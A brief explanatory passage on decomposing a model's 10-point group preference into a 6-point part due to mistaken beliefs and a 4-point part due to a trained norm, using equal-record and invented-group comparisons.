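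More than one explanation can be right. If the 10-point preference falls to 4 when the records are equal, and the model also favours an invented excluded group by 4 points, beliefs could account for 6 of the points and a trained norm for the other 4. Asking every applicant for a payment record would address the mistaken belief, but removing the remaining 4 points would require changing the model or its instructions.
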